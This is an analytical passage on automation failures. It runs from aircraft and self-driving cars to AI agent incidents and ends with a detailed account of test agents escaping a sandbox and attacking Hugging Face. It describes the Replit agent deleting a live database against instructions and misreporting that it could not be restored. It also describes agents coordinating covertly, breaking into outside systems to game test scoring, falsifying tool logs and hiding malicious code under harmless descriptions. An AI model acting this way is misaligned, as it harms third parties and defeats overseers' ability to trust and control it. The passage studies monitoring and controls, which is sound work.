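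The flight recorders made most of these findings possible by preserving the readings of both sensors and every movement of the tail on the fatal flight and the one before it. Comparing the two flights shows that knowledge of the fault and a practised response made a difference, but also how much the design relied on the crew. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and stay off when they disagree, which does not require the crew to diagnose anything.

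### Automation that outperformed people

Some systems have saved people who could not save themselves. In late 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his aircraft dived. His instructor called to him over the radio without effect, and the system recovered the aircraft.

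The Air Force and its partners credit the system with saving more than ten pilots. In each case, organisations with an interest in the result judged from recorded flight data that the pilot would otherwise have hit the ground. That judgement is hard to doubt in the Arizona case.

More human involvement could not have helped an unconscious pilot, but the designers still included the provisions that Shneiderman asked for. The system shows the pilot converging arrows as a collision approaches, and the pilot can override it or switch it off. It intervenes only at the last moment because pilots would disable a system that kept interrupting deliberate low flying. Engineers can check the recorded data to see whether each intervention was necessary.

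*Making Automation Work* (Greengard, 2009) compares 1.4 airliner crashes per million departures in 1989 with 0.2 fatal accidents per million in 2008. Cockpits became much more automated over that period. Because the first figure includes crashes that killed nobody, the improvement was smaller than sevenfold. Training, maintenance and air traffic control also improved. Still, the trend is hard to reconcile with the view that automation makes flying more dangerous overall.

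The best comparisons of self-driving cars with human drivers concern Waymo. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. They estimated that the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar roads in the same cities. Because such crashes are rare, the range of plausible values was wide, from 39 to 99 per cent. The researchers work for Waymo, but independent reviewers assessed the study for the journal, and the company publishes data that others can check.

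A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, published in *Heliyon* in 2024, used insurance claims instead of crash reports. This avoids one problem with crash reports, which is that human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own. In 3.8 million miles, Waymo had no bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have been expected to generate about four. If Waymo's true rate had equalled the human one, the probability of no claims would have been less than 2 per cent.

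Neither comparison can yet show whether autonomous vehicles cause fewer deaths than human drivers. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about an even chance of driving 56.7 million miles without a death. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's rate was lower would take about 250 million miles without a death. City driving and motorway driving also carry different risks, so the national average is only a rough guide.

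Waymo chooses where its cars drive and can suspend them in bad conditions, while human averages include drunk and exhausted drivers. Crash rates also leave out blocked ambulances and many illegal passes of school buses, which rarely end in a collision. The most important limit for this subject is that the studies compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, not with the same cars under more or less oversight. Waymo's results include the work of its remote assistants and the corrections its engineers make from its logs. The results are therefore good evidence against putting a person back in the driver's seat, but they do not show that the company could do without its records.

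In January 2026, a car with an automated driving system hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she ran out from between stopped vehicles as the car approached at 17 mph, and the car braked before hitting her. A remote agent became involved after the collision, calling the emergency services and directing the car to the kerb. Investigators have video from the car and a school camera, which should help them establish whether the car could have stopped in time. They have not yet determined the cause.

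### What accidents can prove

A single investigation can prove that a certain kind of failure is possible and show how it happened. It cannot show how likely the failure is, because investigators study systems that went wrong. Suppose that 60 per cent of a set of accidents involved a poor display. Whether poor displays are dangerous depends on how common they are in systems that did not crash. If *a* is the share of accidents with a poor display and *f* is the share of all operating hours with one, the accident rate with poor displays relative to the rate without them is

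*a*(1 − *f*) / *f*(1 − *a*)

Suppose 60 per cent of crashes involve systems with poor displays. If those systems account for 20 per cent of operating hours, they crash six times as often per hour as the rest. If they account for 60 per cent of hours, the two rates are equal, and at 90 per cent they crash less often than the rest.

Both 737 MAX aircraft that crashed lacked the sensor alert, but this is little evidence that its absence contributed to the crashes. More than 80 per cent of the fleet lacked the alert, so two aircraft picked at random would both have lacked it at least 64 per cent of the time. The case against the missing alert therefore depends on the investigators' account of what engineers would have done with it, which is reasonably strong for the Lion Air crash and weak for the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

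Operating hours are seldom available for such a calculation. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first overdose, but that does not give a rate for the other ten Therac-25 machines. There may also have been more accidents than the six known ones. Leveson and Turner cite a government study which found that American regulators learned of less than 1 per cent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. The injuries in the six known cases were eventually too severe to overlook, but doctors might have mistaken a reaction to twice the intended dose for a normal effect of the treatment.

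Lists of causes also omit failures that left no record. Investigators found only a probable cause for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander because they had no record of its last minutes. The Hamilton overdose was recorded as a switch failure until later accidents pointed to software. Analysts who count causes in accident files will therefore undercount faults in systems that keep poor logs, where better logs would be most useful.

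Hindsight has the opposite effect, making a missing or ignored warning look more decisive than it was. An investigator who knows that the eighth server failed can easily pick out the 97 emails. To judge whether staff should have noticed them, the investigator must also read the other emails staff received that morning and on mornings when nothing went wrong. The same applies to the Tyler operator, who had seen the machine stop many times for harmless reasons. A warning that would have stood out is good evidence for better feedback, while one that looked like dozens of harmless ones is better evidence for fewer alarms or for an interlock that does not depend on anyone noticing.

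## Failures of AI software agents

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it still had the access it needed to delete the database.

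Lemkin was the first to notice the deletion. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it. An agent's own report is a poor check on the damage it has done, much as the Royal Majesty's satellite receiver was a poor check on the autopilot, which got its positions from that receiver. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This separation protects live data even if the agent ignores an instruction and nobody is watching.

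In this case the agent harmed its user. In 2026, agents broke into the systems of organisations that had never used them and did not know the agents were there.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to customers' agents, because the company wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

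Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to earn a passing score. They reached the internet, found one another through an improvised message board, and searched for information about the test. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93 per cent were from the unsolved group.

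Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could pass off a cheated answer as a genuine one. OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack gained them nothing.

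The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some of its private source code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such tests, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents had administrator rights over parts of the company's systems and could have done more damage, so the damage was small largely because of what they were looking for.

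### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July security incident |
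| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | A server that supplied software to the agents had failed, and staff found unauthorised administrator access | They rebuilt the server, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
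| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI's response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse. Two weeks before the attack, its staff read the alert, identified the test that had caused it, and discovered that agents were using the server as a message board. At Knight Capital, by contrast, staff generally did not read the emails that could have warned them. However, OpenAI's test was supposed to make agents look for security weaknesses, so a network scan may have looked like an attempt at the task that went too far.

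On 5 July, the responders treated the problem as a compromised server. They removed the login details that the agents had shared and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but the leaders did not realise what the board was for. By 8 July, the agents had internet access again and had started a new board.

The team that saw the forbidden activity in May had information that the July responders needed. United Airlines' 1974 warning to its pilots never reached TWA, a different airline, but OpenAI only had to pass its warning from one part of the company to another.

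### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security software uses a language model to sort alerts, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

Hugging Face published a more detailed account on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the account covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, starting with the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average. Several of Hugging Face's tools reacted, but nobody raised the alert's priority as they should have, so staff did not get the full picture during the attack. Hugging Face has since improved its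 alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The logs were also hard to use. A simple search found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys because the agents had encoded their data. Hugging Face used AI tools to decode the records and reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first had refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and advises other companies to have a model they can run themselves tested and ready before they need it.

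OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned a later intrusion into its own systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. The two companies then found other matches in their records. OpenAI's monitoring therefore prompted the investigation, but Hugging Face's records helped to identify the attacker.

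Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### How long other incidents took to surface

An earlier intrusion took much longer to become known. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion.

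Other developers had similar trouble. Fiddler AI's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Is Every AI Team's Cautionary Tale* reports that Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three companies during tests, and that two of the companies never noticed. Fiddler AI sells monitoring software, so it has a reason to stress such cases. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the tests went back to April. Fiddler AI also reports that a Meta model breached an outside service some weeks later.

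In the table, the disclosure delay runs from the harmful action until the operator told the victim or the public.

| Incident | Detection delay | Disclosure delay | First detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | | | Operator |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 9 days | 9 days to the victim, 10 to the public | Victim |
| Australian Medicare files, June 2026 | 6 to 11 weeks | 12 weeks to the government | |
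| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | | 3 to 4 months to the public, for the earliest | |

These cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and they exclude undetected intrusions. Hugging Face is also an unusually capable victim, with its own security specialists and AI tools. Since two of the companies in Anthropic's tests noticed nothing, a developer cannot rely on outsiders to tell it when its agents have escaped.

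The law may not require a developer to report such an escape either. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the EU AI Act's reporting rules probably do not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market. American crash-reporting rules for automated cars also cover cars that are being tested. An agent with internet access can harm strangers during a test just as a car on a public road can, so the exemption is hard to justify for tests that might reach outside systems.

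### What METR could reconstruct

Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received a far more detailed record than investigators of the Mars Polar Lander had. It contained over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They could match messages to the agents that wrote them and trace the attack from the first request for help to the theft of data.

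In the middle of the attack, one agent's reasoning included the words "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". Anyone who read this at the time would have known that something was badly wrong, but no person was reading the transcripts as the agents produced them, and OpenAI had not connected its automated monitors to this test. The record existed on 11 July, and OpenAI did not learn what was in it until after 19 July.

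People could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. If each contained a million words, which is probably an underestimate for many of them, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 43 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the material, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI.

The summaries were often unreliable. One analysis left out a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. When one of them submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled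 them, although they found no instance of it.

The transcripts had defects of their own:

- At least 96 of them, about 7 per cent, contained falsified records of tool use. All the examples the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would be harder to spot.
- Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Together, they covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board.
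- Individual actions had no times attached, so the researchers had to estimate them. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The falsified entries are especially worrying because tool records are normally the most dependable part of a trace. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, unless the two reports describe different runs or different copies of the logs.

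OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that hosted it, so the agents could have deleted messages before OpenAI copied them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents deleted anything important. A continuous copy in storage that the agents could not reach would have removed the doubt.

The investigation had limited independence. OpenAI agreed on the questions with the researchers, chose the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers took no payment and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned changes would work. According to The Decoder, METR has called for broader investigations that would trace such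 behaviour back to a model's training and test the proposed remedies. METR acknowledges that these could take weeks or months.

### Would a monitor have caught it?

OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning, known as chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI claims that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

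That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitor after the attack, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour, so the monitor should do well on this incident. Its performance on a different sort of incident would be better evidence, particularly if reported with its rate of false alarms.

Fortune (2026) is too pessimistic in concluding that chain-of-thought monitoring may not be a very effective defence. Greenblatt had told the magazine that the AI analysis of the transcripts was often wrong or missing key details, but explaining how 700 agents cooperated over several days is much harder than noticing that one of them is using a stolen password. A monitor can therefore misunderstand the agents' plan and still be right to alert a person. The more serious worry is that a monitor might accept an agent's excuses, as the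 analysis model sometimes did.

Küsters objects that spotting a problem in one transcript is different from running a useful alarm across millions of them. Suppose a developer has a million agent runs a month and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. That makes about 33 false alarms a day, which would take nearly 17 hours to review at half an hour each. A company can hire enough people to do this, but it may find it harder to keep reviewers from assuming that every alarm is false.

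### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the rule also covers ordinary use with tools. The monitors examine sequences of actions as well as single ones. For example, a search, a login and a file transfer can each be innocent alone but together amount to theft if the login belongs to someone else.

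OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software finding something suspicious. For the most severe alerts, the company calls someone at any hour. If the responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This last rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June better than the extra monitoring does, because the staff on duty that day had a genuine alert and let the test continue. Under the new rule, uncertainty would be a reason to stop. But the rule would have helped only if OpenAI had classed the network scan as severe, and a scan during a hacking test might not have qualified. The company is still defining severity and deciding who has the authority to stop a run.

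OpenAI was slow to stop all the runs in July. It began ending the ExploitGym runs soon after it investigated the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July it found another version still running. It is now building tools that can halt every run of a given type at once and would eventually end a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert.

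OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The pause gave engineers time to strengthen the test environment and look for the causes of the behaviour. They found that models' probing of restrictions had increased over one of the runs that produced the research model. They also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions, an incentive that better monitoring of finished agents would not remove.

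OpenAI has proposed that safety cases should cover monitoring too. A useful safety case would need a measured result, such as the share of staged violations that led staff to pause a run within the time limit. A list of installed monitors would not be enough, because OpenAI had capable monitors in July but was not using them where the attack began. OpenAI's plan to test its controls regularly with automated probes could supply the measurements.

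### Faulty tests or misplaced trust

One explanation for these incidents is that the developers set up their tests badly. Anadolu Agency describes Anthropic's tests as misconfigured. OpenAI gave its agents broken tasks, let them share login details on a common server, and switched off protections that its customers' agents have. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its normal instructions and the software around its commercial agents could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. On this view, the July attack is weak evidence of how companies' everyday agents behave.

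The explanation fits OpenAI's case only partly. The company had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through unknown flaws that checking the settings more carefully would not have found. The explanation also leaves out the decisions people made after the warnings in May and June. And Replit's agent deleted a customer's database in ordinary use.

The rival explanation is that developers routinely rely on agents to behave well. Replit's user had to rely on the agent because his instruction was the only thing protecting the live data. OpenAI did not rely on good behaviour in the same way, since it had built a sandbox to contain misbehaving agents, but it made the mistake of relying on the sandbox so heavily that it left its monitors off. This resembles the pattern Shneiderman described, except that the part OpenAI assumed to be reliable was the sandbox around the agents.

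OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and only about 1,200 used the main message board. Some of those refused to take part in the attack, and one wrote that the others' actions were "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in, even though they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The refusals did not protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of other agents carried on.
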